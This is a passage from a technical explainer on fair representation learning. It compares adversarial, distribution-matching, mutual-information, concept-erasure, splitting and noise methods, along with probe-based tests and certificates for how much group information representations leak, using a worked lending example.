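Here D is the average logarithm of the probability that the adversary assigns to each person's true group. If the adversary is always certain and right, D is 0. If Z contains no information about group, the adversary's best prediction for the invented lender is a 70% probability of A and a 30% probability of B for everyone, and D is −0.61.

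Training alternates between updating the encoder, decoder and predictor to lower L and updating the adversary to raise D, with the other components held fixed each time. Without the other two terms in L, the encoder could minimise D by giving everyone the same Z. A producer that does not plan to reuse Z for other tasks can set α to zero.

It is difficult to keep the encoder and adversary in balance. Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder receives very weak gradients, which are used to update its weights, when the adversary is too good, and uninformative gradients when the adversary is too poor. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a level such as 90%, and to pause the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below a level such as 60%. The encoder can also lower D by swapping the groups' positions in Z instead of mixing them. The adversary's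 rule then predicts the wrong group, and D falls far below −0.61 until the adversary learns the reversed rule. The networks can repeat this cycle without making Z any fairer.

Madras and colleagues kept this design in their method, LAFTR, but changed the adversary's score to match the fairness criterion. For demographic parity, the score is

P(guess A | S = A) + P(guess B | S = B) − 1

In the district example, an adversary that guesses "B" for northerners and "A" for southerners scores 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. An adversary that always guesses "A" is correct for about 70% of applicants but scores zero.

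The score is the difference between how often members of each group are guessed to be "A". The highest possible score is therefore the statistical distance between the groups' distributions of Z, and no consumer of Z can have a parity gap larger than this distance.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y. Its score is the sum of the same quantity calculated separately for people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, and it sets an upper limit on the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. For equal opportunity, one of these two terms is enough.

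Scoring each group separately also keeps a small group from being ignored. In Edwards and Storkey's loss, every person counts equally. If group B made up only 3% of the lender's applicants, the best adversary's D would differ by only 0.13 between a representation that reveals everyone's group and one that reveals nobody's, compared with 0.61 if group B made up 30%. The same β would put much less pressure on the encoder to hide group membership. Because LAFTR scores each group separately, its best adversary's score ranges from 0 to 1 whatever the groups' sizes.

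On the Adult data, the adversary score designed for a given fairness criterion usually gave the best accuracy when the gap between groups had to be small. Results at larger gaps were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They also note that their score can be hard to optimise with gradients.

### When the adversary is too weak

LAFTR's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but training produces only the best one the algorithm finds. A consumer with a stronger model may therefore recover group information that the adversary missed, as Chouldechova and Roth warned. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) notes the same limitation in its own method, which uses dampening to stabilise the interaction between encoder and adversary. The paper reports better removal of group information and better reconstruction than the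 existing approach, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

Suppose an encoder gives everyone in group A the value 0.500 and everyone in group B the value 0.501. An adversary whose output changes only slowly with Z gives nearly the same answer for both groups, so the penalty almost disappears. But anyone who rescales the values, a routine step before training a classifier, can separate the groups perfectly. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary rescaling exposed the protected attribute in the output of some adversarial methods.

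### Matching the groups' distributions

A producer can also penalise the distance between the groups' distributions of Z directly. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one group's values of Z would have to move to match the other group's distribution. A network called a critic estimates this distance. It assigns each Z a number, with a limit on how fast that number can change as Z changes, and is trained to make the difference between the groups' average numbers as large as possible. The encoder is trained to reduce that difference.

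This method still alternates between two networks, but it measures how far apart the groups are, using the Wasserstein distance, and not just how well a classifier can separate them. If a lender's score can change by at most K per unit of Z, the groups' average scores differ by at most K times this distance. Feng and colleagues add that no classifier can then predict the group better than guessing, but this is true only if the distance is exactly zero. In the example with values of 0.500 and 0.501, the distance is 0.001, yet a threshold between the two values identifies everyone's group.

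Louizos and colleagues avoid a second network by using a fixed formula, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a measure of similarity between two people, called a kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ × squared distance between z and z′)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let a be the average similarity between members of group A, b the average between members of group B, and c the average between a member of A and a member of B. Then

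MMD² = a + b − 2c

With unlimited data and this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it detects differences that the 2013 parity loss missed. In the earlier prototype example, the first weight was 0.5 throughout group A and either 1 or 0 in group B. With γ = 1, the squared MMD of that weight is 1 + 0.684 − 2 × 0.779 = 0.126.

The result depends on γ. With γ = 0.01, everyone looks similar and the squared MMD falls to about 0.00002, too small to have much effect on training. With a very large γ, only very close neighbours count as similar, and a batch may contain too few of them for a useful comparison.

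### The variational fair autoencoder

Louizos and colleagues added this penalty to a variational autoencoder, a network that describes each person by a normal distribution and samples Z from it. Their encoder and decoder both receive the group S. Because the decoder already has S, storing it in Z does not improve the reconstruction. Another term keeps each person's distribution close to a standard normal distribution, which is the same for both groups.

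These features do not fully remove group information from Z. If Y is correlated with S, the part of the loss that rewards predicting Y can bring group information back, and the MMD penalty counteracts this. In each training step, the algorithm encodes a batch of 100 people, draws a Z for each, splits the batch by group and calculates the penalty. It then changes the weights to lower the total loss, including this penalty. Louizos and colleagues approximated the full MMD formula by converting each Z into 500 random cosine features and comparing the groups' averages on those, which avoids comparing every pair of people.

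The batch size matters for small groups. If a group makes up 3% of the data, a batch of 100 contains three of its members on average, so the penalty will vary widely between batches.

Louizos and colleagues also tested a case where removal and accuracy conflict little. They used face photographs, with the direction of the light as S and the person's identity as Y. Classifier accuracy for light direction fell from 96% on the original images to about 50% on Z, while accuracy for identity rose from 78% to about 85%. Lighting is unrelated to identity, so removing it made the faces easier to compare, whereas sex in the Adult data is correlated with the outcome.

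### Distances that the producer can calculate

Neither MMD nor the Wasserstein distance equals the statistical distance that limits every consumer's parity gap. Fair normalizing flows make that distance computable. They use a separate encoder for each group, f_A and f_B, and both encoders are invertible, meaning that each Z corresponds to exactly one record X within the group. If p_A is the density of records in group A, the density of Z in that group follows from the rule for changing variables. For a single feature it is

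q_A(z) = p_A(x) / |f_A′(x)|, where z = f_A(x)

The producer calculates q_B in the same way and can then evaluate both densities at any Z to estimate the statistical distance, which is half the total area between the two curves. Training lowers both this distance and the prediction loss.

Suppose incomes are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000 in group A, and a mean of $30,000 and a standard deviation of $5,000 in group B. If each group's encoder subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, Z has a standard normal distribution in both groups, so the distance between the two distributions is zero. Someone in group A who earns $60,000 and someone in group B who earns $35,000 both get Z = 1. The encoders preserve each person's position within their group but remove the difference between the groups.

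The calculated distance is accurate only if the estimates of p_A and p_B are accurate. If group B contains a few very high earners whom the estimated curve leaves out, the real distributions of Z differ even though the calculated distance is zero. Estimating a density also becomes harder as the number of features grows. Because each group has its own encoder, the producer must know every new person's group.

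### The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose another way to compare distributions. Their penalty uses the same three average similarities as MMD:

D_CS = log a + log b − 2 log c

MMD depends on the differences between these averages, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty depends on their ratio. Suppose the kernel is so narrow that a and b are 0.01 and c is 0.001. Members of the two groups are then much less similar to each other than to people in their own group, but the squared MMD is only 0.018, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is 4.6.

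Liu and colleagues also prove that for normal distributions, their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference. They present this tighter bound as an advantage, although it means that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small penalty, not the reverse. Their experiments are a stronger argument for the method. They report smaller gaps at competitive accuracy on four tabular datasets and one image dataset.

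Their penalty compares predictions across groups, not embeddings. It can make one classifier fairer, but it does not restrict what another consumer could do with the network's internal representation, Z. A producer could apply the same formula to Z.

### Limiting mutual information

Mutual information, I(Z; S), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, on average. It is zero only if Z and S are independent. For the invented lender, the uncertainty about an applicant's group is 0.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Knowing the applicant's district reduces it to 0.37 nats, so the district carries 0.24 nats of information about the group.

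Gupta and colleagues prove that mutual information limits the parity gap of any classifier that uses only Z. In their theorem, I(Z; S) is at least as large as a function that depends on the groups' shares and rises with the gap. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a simple version:

gap ≤ √( I(Z; S) / (2 × π_A × π_B) )

Here π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population. For the district, the limit is 0.76, slightly above the largest possible gap of 0.7. The limit is useful only when the information is very small. With 0.01 nats, the lender's gap could be as large as 15 percentage points, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would require reducing the information to about 0.001 nats. If group B made up only 3% of applicants, the gap could be as large as 41 points with 0.01 nats.

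The theorem also explains the weakness of adversarial training. If an adversary scores D in Edwards and Storkey's loss, the mutual information for this lender is at least 0.61 + D. When D is −0.60, Z carries at least 0.01 nats of group information, but it could carry much more that the adversary missed. Training the encoder therefore reduces a lower bound on the mutual information, but the producer needs a low upper bound.

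To get an upper limit, Gupta and colleagues split the quantity into two parts:

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

The information that the representation Z contains about the group S equals the information Z contains about the record X, minus the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows S. This holds when Z depends only on X, which may include S, and on random noise.

The first part cannot exceed the average divergence between each person's distribution of Z and a standard normal distribution, which is easy to calculate. For the second part, the method uses a contrastive test, in which a scoring function compares a person's record with that person's own Z and with the Z values of other people in the same group. If the function reliably gives the matching pair a higher score, Z must contain information about the record beyond what the group reveals. This gives a lower limit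 on the second part, and subtracting it from the upper limit on the first gives an upper limit on I(Z; S). Unlike a variational autoencoder, the method does not need a decoder that can rebuild the whole record.

The full objective, which the algorithm maximises, is

I(Y; Z | S) − β × [ I(Z; X) − λ × I(Z; X | S) ]

The first term rewards information about the outcome Y within each group. An ordinary prediction loss would conflict with the penalty, because it would also reward information in Z about the group whenever the group helps predict Y. In tests on Adult, this change reduced the gap with a much smaller loss of accuracy. A possible drawback is that some information may help predict Y only in combination with S, and a consumer without S cannot use it.

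In each training step, the algorithm draws Z for a batch, compares matching and non-matching pairs within each group, and updates the encoder, the predictor and the scoring function together. All three are trained on the same objective, so training doesn't alternate between opposing networks as adversarial training does. β controls the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Gupta and colleagues trained the model once, then changed β in small steps, continuing from the existing weights each time. This produced 30 versions of the encoder in 780 passes through the data, whereas training all 30 from scratch takes 6,000.

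They scored each method on its accuracy over the whole range of parity gaps, with a maximum score of 1. On Adult, their method scored 0.31, the next best 0.25, and LAFTR 0.16. However, they found that λ = 2 worked better than the value of 1 that follows from the formula. With λ = 2, the term in square brackets is no longer an upper limit on the mutual information. The theorem still holds for the true amount of information in Z, but a low training penalty no longer proves that this amount is small.

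### Editing a model that already exists

Many organisations use embeddings from a large network that another company trained, and retraining it may be impossible or too expensive. Concept erasure corrects the network's embeddings without changing the network. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues published the best-known method, LEACE, in 2023. It calculates a single linear correction from averages and covariances, without iterative training.

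Let μ_A and μ_B be the groups' average embeddings, μ the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and δ = μ_A − μ_B. For two groups, and when Σ is invertible, the corrected embedding is

Z′ = Z − δ × [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Z − μ) ] / [ δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ ]

The fraction measures how far a person lies along the direction that separates the averages. For the invented lender, it is 0.3 at the average of group A and −0.7 at the average of group B, so the correction moves both averages to μ. Many corrections would equalise the averages, and LEACE uses the covariances to find the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by squared distance. The producer can then apply the correction to new people's embeddings without knowing their group.

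If the groups have the same average embedding, no linear classifier trained with a standard convex loss, such as logistic regression, can predict S with lower loss than one that gives everyone the same score. A linear classifier's average score is then the same in every group. Because the loss is convex, replacing each individual score with that average cannot increase the average loss in any group.

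This guarantee is weaker than the phrase "no linear classifier can recover S" suggests. In the prototype example, the averages already match, so LEACE would change nothing. A lender applying a threshold could still produce a gap of 0.5, and a non-linear classifier could still identify everyone's group. Equal averages therefore do not ensure that S is independent of every linear function of the embedding, which is how Mogharabin and colleagues summarise LEACE's guarantee. A later version, QLEACE, also removes information that quadratic functions can detect, which would cover this example but not every non-linear pattern.

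### Kernel independence in KINDER

Mogharabin and colleagues' method, KINDER, extends erasure to non-linear patterns. It converts each embedding into many random cosine features, which Louizos and colleagues also used to speed up MMD. It then finds and removes the directions in which the groups' average features differ. This linear edit of the cosine features corresponds to a non-linear edit of the original embedding. KINDER can also match the groups' covariances and higher-order statistics.

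The method equalises only the statistics that the producer has chosen. Mogharabin and colleagues' proof that the edited representation is fully independent of S assumes either that those statistics are rich enough to identify the groups' distributions, or that the groups differ by linear transformations and shifts of the same underlying data. Using a finite number of cosine features adds further approximation error.

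The comparison between KINDER and LEACE used embeddings from BERT, a language model, on two datasets. BIOS contains biographies labelled by occupation, and Moji contains short social media posts. The gap in the table is the largest difference between groups in the true positive rate for any class, in percentage points.

| | BERT alone | With LEACE | With KINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS, accuracy | 80.9% | 80.7% | 81.9% |
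| BIOS, largest gap | 47.3 | 45.2 | 41.5 |
| Moji, accuracy | 80.1% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| Moji, largest gap | 25.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 |

LEACE hardly changed accuracy, but it did little to reduce the gaps and slightly widened one. This is consistent with its guarantee, which concerns predicting the group, not error rates among people with the same outcome. KINDER reduced the gaps more, but the remaining 41.5-point gap in BIOS is still very large.

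Editing embeddings after training can also lower accuracy because the network's final layers no longer fit them. The original model was 91.9% accurate on hospital records from the MIMIC-IV dataset. Applying KINDER and fitting a new linear classifier reduced accuracy to 80.6%, and doing the same with LEACE reduced it to 78.3%. When Mogharabin and colleagues built KINDER into the network and trained everything together, accuracy was 92.0% and the gap between racial groups fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points. Much of the loss therefore came from replacing the final layers, not from removing group information.

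### Splitting the embedding

A network can collect group information in a separate part of the embedding instead of erasing it. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides the embedding's dimensions into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it does not. The method is a form of distribution matching. Its loss penalises dependence between S and the Fair Space and rewards dependence between S and the Sensitive Space.

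FairSplit measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel formula closely related to MMD. For two groups, and with a kernel that treats two people as similar in S only if they belong to the same group,

HSIC = 2 × π_A² × π_B² × MMD²

For the same MMD, HSIC is about 50 times smaller when group B makes up 3% of the population than when it makes up 30%. A producer with a small group may therefore need a much larger penalty weight.

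Each training step has two parts. The algorithm first updates the network with the division of dimensions held fixed. It then recalculates the division. For each dimension, V_Y is the variation among people with the same outcome, and V_S is the variation among people in the same group. The dimension gets the value

V_S / (V_Y + V_S)

The algorithm averages this value over successive batches and assigns the dimension to the Fair Space if the average is above 0.5. A dimension with V_Y = 1 and V_S = 3 gets 0.75. The dimension's values vary less among people with the same outcome than among people in the same group, which suggests that it describes the outcome more than the group.

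Shkabrii and colleagues tested FairSplit on celebrity photographs, with a label for attractiveness as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. An ordinary network had a parity gap of 52.8 points. Penalising HSIC on the whole embedding reduced it to 26.6, and the full method reduced it to 18.3, keeping 334 of the 512 dimensions. Average precision, which measures how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones, fell from 84.5 to 80.4. The two groups' base rates differ by 40 points in this dataset, so by Zhao and Gordon's bound, a gap of 18.3 means the groups' error rates must add up to at least 21.7 points. In a separate experiment that varied only the difference in base rates, the loss of average precision grew from 0.9 to 6.7 as the difference grew from 5 to 45 points.

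The method's guarantee covers the difference in average scores from a linear classifier, and it loosens as the smallest group shrinks. As with LEACE, group information can remain in non-linear patterns, and Shkabrii and colleagues report that a non-linear probe could still recover S from the Fair Space. Training also depends on accurate group labels. The gap rose to 28.0 points when 30% of the labels were missing, and the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong.

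### Adding noise

*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weights of a trained image or language model fixed and adds two small sets of layers, called adapters, which produce a task embedding and a sensitive embedding. The method limits the length of the sensitive embedding to C, adds normally distributed noise to it, and joins it to the task embedding. A classifier then predicts Y from the combined embedding.

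The training loss has four parts. The first two reward accurate predictions of Y and S. The third penalises similarity between the two embeddings and, through HSIC, dependence between the task embedding and S. The fourth penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions of Y. A training step updates only the adapters and classifiers. The prediction loss for Y does not affect the sensitive adapter through the noisy embedding, so the sensitive adapter keeps specialising in S.

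Adding more noise leaves less group information in the sensitive embedding. Suppose the two groups lie at opposite ends of the permitted range, 2C apart. If the noise has a standard deviation of C in each dimension, an observer who knows both positions can identify the group 84% of the time when the groups are equally large. With a standard deviation of 4C, this falls to 60%. Only the penalties reduce group information in the task embedding. Tang and colleagues report that the whole method made S harder to predict and narrowed the gaps on three datasets. They also add noise when the model makes decisions, so the same applicant could receive a different answer on a second attempt.

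### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on who will use the representation Z. A producer that gives Z to unknown consumers needs a penalty that compares whole distributions, such as MMD or mutual information, because those consumers can use any pattern left in Z. An organisation that trains the only classifier can instead penalise that classifier's predictions, which requires removing less information. LEACE suits an intermediate case, where consumers use linear models and the producer cares about average scores.

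Limited access to the model or to group labels narrows the options further. LEACE, KINDER and FairNVT work with a network that the producer cannot retrain. The variational fair autoencoder and fair normalizing flows need each new person's group, which may rule them out in lending. LEACE, KINDER, FairSplit and FairNVT need group labels only for the training data.

The choice of method also depends on the fairness criterion. For equalized odds, LAFTR gives the adversary the outcome, and a producer using MMD can calculate it separately for people who repaid and people who did not. Gupta and colleagues leave equalized odds to future work, and LEACE equalizes only the groups' overall averages, which does not provide it. If one group is small, the producer should check how the penalty weights it and draw batches that contain enough of its members.

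Published results do not show which method is best, because the comparisons here all come from papers that propose one of the methods being compared. LEACE requires only one calculation, so a producer with an existing network can try it first. If a non-linear model can still predict the group from the edited embeddings, the producer has a reason to use a method that requires more computation.

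## Testing whether the protected attribute can still be recovered

A producer can check an encoder by training a separate model, called a probe, to predict the protected attribute S from the representation Z, as a consumer who wants to discriminate might. If the probe does better than guessing, Z still contains group information. If it does no better, either the information is gone or the probe was too weak to find it.

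### Running the test

The producer first freezes the encoder's weights and encodes the records of people who were not in its training data. The producer then fits several kinds of probe, such as logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks, on one group of these people, picks the best probe using a second group, and scores it on the rest. Picking and scoring on the same people would exaggerate the result, because the best of many useless probes will beat chance by luck.

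The producer should report the strongest probe's result, not the average across probes, because a consumer can choose any model. An average would make the representation look safer each time the producer added a weak probe.

The test also has to match the fairness criterion. For equalized odds, the producer runs it separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0. A single probe trained on everyone could guess the group from the outcome, which this criterion allows Z to reveal.

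### From a probe's score to a parity gap

The most useful score is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares that the probe gets right in each group:

BA = ½ × [ P(guess A | S = A) + P(guess B | S = B) ]

For demographic parity, LAFTR scores its adversary as twice the balanced accuracy minus one. This score equals the parity gap of a lender that approves everyone the probe guesses to be in group A. Any approval rule can also serve as a probe that guesses "A" for the people it approves, so the largest parity gap that any consumer of Z could cause is twice the best possible balanced accuracy minus one. In the district example, the best balanced accuracy is 85%, which gives the same gap of 0.7 as before.

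A probe with a balanced accuracy of 62% shows that a gap of 24 points between the groups is possible. A score of 38% is just as informative, since a consumer of the representation can reverse the guesses. A score of 50% doesn't rule out a gap, because a better probe might reach 62%. With 500 people from each group in the test sample, the 24-point estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

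Ordinary accuracy can hide a large gap when the groups differ in size. Suppose an encoder gives 400 of the lender's 700 applicants in group A the value 1, and gives everyone else, including all 300 in group B, the value 2. No probe can be right about more than 70% of applicants, which is also the score for guessing "A" every time. Yet if the lender approves only applicants with the value 1, it approves 57% of group A and nobody in group B. The best balanced accuracy is 79%, compared with 50% for guessing "A" every time.

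Some studies report AUC instead. An AUC above 0.5 also proves that a gap is possible, because some threshold on the probe's score must produce a gap of at least 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC)). For an AUC of 0.68, the gap is at least 20 percentage points.

### Training adversaries and fresh probes

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that the adversary's score during adversarial training can be a misleading test of whether S can still be recovered, even though the adversary predicts S throughout. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either sentiment or whether the message mentioned another user, and trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the encoded message. Each group made up half of the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

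During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture on the same data.

| Task | Protected attribute | Probe, no adversarial training | Probe after adversarial training | Possible gap after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
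| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but very little of it for gender. A fresh probe can fit a fixed encoder, whereas a training adversary has to follow one that keeps changing, so the probe succeeded without a larger model or better data. The probe for race in the sentiment task did even better on messages that neither network had seen, reaching 59.7%.

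Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries and heavier penalties, which helped in some settings but not in others. Using five adversaries at once lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. No configuration removed all the group information. Rare words may be part of the reason. The probes consistently predicted the writer's race correctly for some messages, and these contained rarer words than messages on which the probes disagreed. The encoder may have seen those words too few times to learn to disguise them.

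Information about race is hard to remove here because a model assigned the race labels using the writer's location and vocabulary, so the language of a message predicted them unusually well. The results for gender and age do not have this problem, since annotators took those labels from LinkedIn profiles.

### Eight methods under the same probes

*10 Years of Fair Representations* reports the largest comparison of this kind, covering eight methods and six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank marketing dataset, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each of 15 random splits of the data, the researchers tuned each method and trained it with 11 penalty weights, ranging from no fairness penalty to only the fairness penalty. They then used AutoML, software that searches through many kinds of models and settings, to predict S from each representation. They fitted about 225,000 models,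 plus a further 110,000 through AutoML.

| Method | How it tries to remove group information | AutoML's success with a strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Random 0-or-1 outputs, penalty on mutual information | Falls towards chance |
| DetBinaryMI | The same with rounding and no randomness | Falls towards chance |
| Variational fair autoencoder | Random Z, MMD penalty | Falls towards chance |
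| ICVAE | Random Z, limit on mutual information | Falls towards chance |
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty, no randomness | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Moves group information into one variable and sets it to zero | Often well above chance |
| LFR | Prototype weights | Often well above chance |

The four methods that worked all use randomness or coarse rounding, and two comparisons suggest that this matters more than the choice of penalty. The variational fair autoencoder and Deep Domain Confusion both penalise MMD, but only the autoencoder, which draws Z at random, brought recovery of the protected attribute close to chance. BinaryMI still worked when the researchers replaced its randomness with rounding. The study used the AIF360 version of LFR, which returns exact weights instead of randomly drawn prototypes.

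The eight methods differed much less in the fairness of their own decisions. On COMPAS, the adversarial method had the best combination of accuracy and parity, yet AutoML could still recover race from its representation. The study's explanation is that when S and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly will also treat the groups roughly equally. A small gap between groups in one classifier's decisions is therefore poor evidence about whether S can be recovered from Z.

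The researchers chose each method's settings for accuracy alone, with the fairness penalty switched off, so other settings might have helped the weaker methods remove more information about the protected attribute. A score near chance, even from AutoML, does not prove that none of this information remains. The study therefore recommends further tests on data whose distributions are known in advance.

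### Why one-to-one networks keep the information

*10 Years of Fair Representations* explains the pattern with a theorem. Suppose every layer of a network is deterministic and one-to-one, meaning that two different records never produce the same output. Anyone who has Z could then, in principle, work backwards to X and predict S from that. The representation must contain exactly as much information about the group as the original data:

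I(Z; S) = I(X; S)

The proof uses entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. Relabelling records one-to-one doesn't change how uncertain we are about which record we have, whether or not we know the group. So H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z | S) = H(X | S). Mutual information is the difference between these two quantities, H(Z) − H(Z | S), so it is also unchanged. The argument holds for any strength of the fairness penalty.

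The paper states the theorem for networks in which each neuron applies a one-to-one activation function, such as tanh, to a weighted sum of its inputs. That condition is not quite enough, because the weighted sums can also give different records the same value. For example, a layer whose weights are all zero gives every record the same output. But for a finite list of different records, only exceptional weights make two outputs exactly equal, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce them.

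The theorem concerns what Z contains and does not guarantee that a probe can extract it. The earlier encoder with values of 0.500 and 0.501 removed no information, but a weak probe may still find no difference between the groups. If the groups overlap in a complicated pattern, even a good probe may need more examples than are available. The AutoML results are therefore needed to show that the remaining information was often usable.

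One of the three main ways around the theorem is the activation function ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and so can merge different records. The study tested a ReLU version of the adversarial method, and AutoML recovered S about equally well at every penalty weight. Training may not merge the right records. When the features take only discrete values, the mutual information changes in jumps, so small adjustments to the network's weights give the algorithm little guidance.

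Another way to remove information from Z is quantization, which means storing Z with few possible values. Every computer already rounds numbers to some extent. For example, the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), never reaches 1 in theory, but in standard 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1 for every x above about 37. This rounding is too fine to remove much information, but rounding each output to 0 or 1 gives many people the same Z.

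The theorem also doesn't apply if Z includes noise, because the same record can then produce different values of Z, and records from different groups can produce the same value. To hide the group, the noise has to be large compared with the distance between the groups. If the two groups have values of 0.500 and 0.501, for example, noise of around 0.0001 would still leave them easy to tell apart.

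### Linear and non-linear probes

A non-linear probe can recover a protected attribute that a linear probe misses. Shkabrii and colleagues tested FairSplit's Fair Space, the part of the embedding that its classifier uses, using logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. For some tests, they trained a small network on features from CLIP, a large image model that they left unchanged.

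| Data | Groups | Chance | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Gap proved by the non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features, four tasks | 2 | 50% | 50–64% | 89–97% | 78–94 points |
| Celebrity photographs, smaller network | 2 | 50% | 88.2% | 94.5% | 89 points |
| Adult | 2 | 50% | 60.5% | 78.5% | 57 points |
| UTKFace photographs | 3 | 33% | 48.9% | 60.6% | 41 points |
| COMPAS | 4 | 25% | 25.3% | 35.2% | 14 points |

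The last column needs a more general formula when there are more than two groups. Let g be the largest possible gap in approval rates between any two of G groups. If a consumer approves only people whom the probe assigns to a particular group, that group's approval rate can exceed a chosen reference group's by at most g. Adding up these limits over all groups gives G × BA ≤ 1 + (G − 1) × g, so g must be at least (G × BA − 1)/(G − 1).

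On Adult, FairSplit's own classifier had a parity gap of only 1 point, but the non-linear probe shows that someone else using the same representation could build a classifier with a gap of 57 points. The probe's balanced accuracy was 78.5% on FairSplit's representation and 79.1% on that of an ordinary network trained without a fairness penalty. FairSplit had made the group harder to detect with a linear model, but only slightly harder with a non-linear one. On COMPAS it did better, lowering the non-linear probe's score from 48.5% to 35.2%.

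These gaps arise when a consumer sets out to discriminate. When Shkabrii and colleagues replaced FairSplit's linear classifier with a non-linear one trained for the ordinary task, the gap on the celebrity photographs rose only from 18.3 to 23.1 points. A producer that trusts its consumers may care more about this 23.1-point gap, but its promise to unknown consumers depends on the larger gap that a discriminating consumer can produce. Whether recoverable group information is itself unfair is a separate question.

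### A certificate from a limited number of cells

No list of probes can include every model that a consumer might use. *FARE* avoids the problem because its encoder has only k cells, which makes the best possible probe easy to calculate. That probe guesses the group whose members are more likely to land in a given person's cell, and its balanced accuracy is

BA = ½ × [ the larger of P(cell | A) and P(cell | B), added up over all cells ]

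Suppose the invented lender's encoder sorts people into three cells, with group A split 50%, 30% and 20% across them and group B split 40%, 30% and 30%. The best balanced accuracy for predicting group from cell is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 55%, so no model that uses only the cell can produce a gap of more than 10 points between the groups.

In practice the producer has to estimate these shares from a sample. *FARE* uses the training data to bound the groups' overall shares, and separate validation data to bound how unevenly the groups could be mixed in each cell. It then uses test data to bound the average over all cells. Together these bounds have at most a 5% chance of error. They require only that the people in the sample are drawn independently from the population, whatever the data's distribution or the consumer's model.

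The allowance for sampling error can be large. In the three-cell example, with 1,000 people in each of the three samples, the certificate would allow a gap of more than 40 points, although the estimated maximum is 10. With 100,000 people in each sample, that limit would fall to about 13 points. Using fewer cells also reduces the allowance, because each cell then contains more people.

The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features. When choosing each question, the algorithm minimises

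(1 − γ) × (mix of outcomes) + γ × (0.5 − mix of groups)

The algorithm measures the mix of outcomes in a branch as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with a positive outcome. It measures the mix of groups the same way, with p as the share of people in one group. It then looks for branches whose members have similar outcomes but come from both groups, and γ sets the balance between these two goals. Everyone in a final branch, or cell, gets the same Z. These cells are easier to inspect than most neural encoders. In one tree with six cells, trained on American income data, a cell contained people over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

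On the Heritage Health data, a classifier trained on one encoder's representation reached 79.3% accuracy with a parity gap of 26.2 points, and the certificate put the maximum gap at 39.1 points. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, 12 to maximize accuracy and 12 to maximize unfairness. All of them had gaps below 39.1 points. Some of the classifiers trained only for accuracy had wider gaps than the first one, so a producer that had measured only the first classifier would have underestimated the risk even from well-meaning consumers.

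Because of this restriction, FARE was up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the original data, even at its most accurate. Its certificates can also be far above the gaps of ordinary classifiers. In one set of health tasks, the certificates were 48 to 73 points for encoders whose classifiers had gaps of at most 20 points.

### A guarantee that relies on an adversary

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, let the producer choose the guarantee in advance. The producer sets ε, the largest acceptable parity gap, and δ, the acceptable chance that the encoder exceeds it. Their method, FRG, then works in four steps:

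1. It reserves part of the data for a final test (a tenth of the training data in the experiments).
2. It trains an encoder on the rest, looking for one that keeps as much information as possible and is likely to pass the test.
3. It freezes that encoder and trains a separate adversary to predict S from Z.
4. It applies the adversary to the reserved people and calculates an upper confidence limit on the difference between the groups. If the limit is at most ε, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

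Suppose the reserved data contain 2,000 people from each group, and the adversary guesses "A" for 53% of group A and 49% of group B. The measured difference is 4 percentage points. With δ = 0.1, Student's t-test, a standard way of calculating confidence limits, adds about 2.6 points, giving an upper limit of about 6.6. The encoder passes if ε is 8 points and fails if ε is 5.

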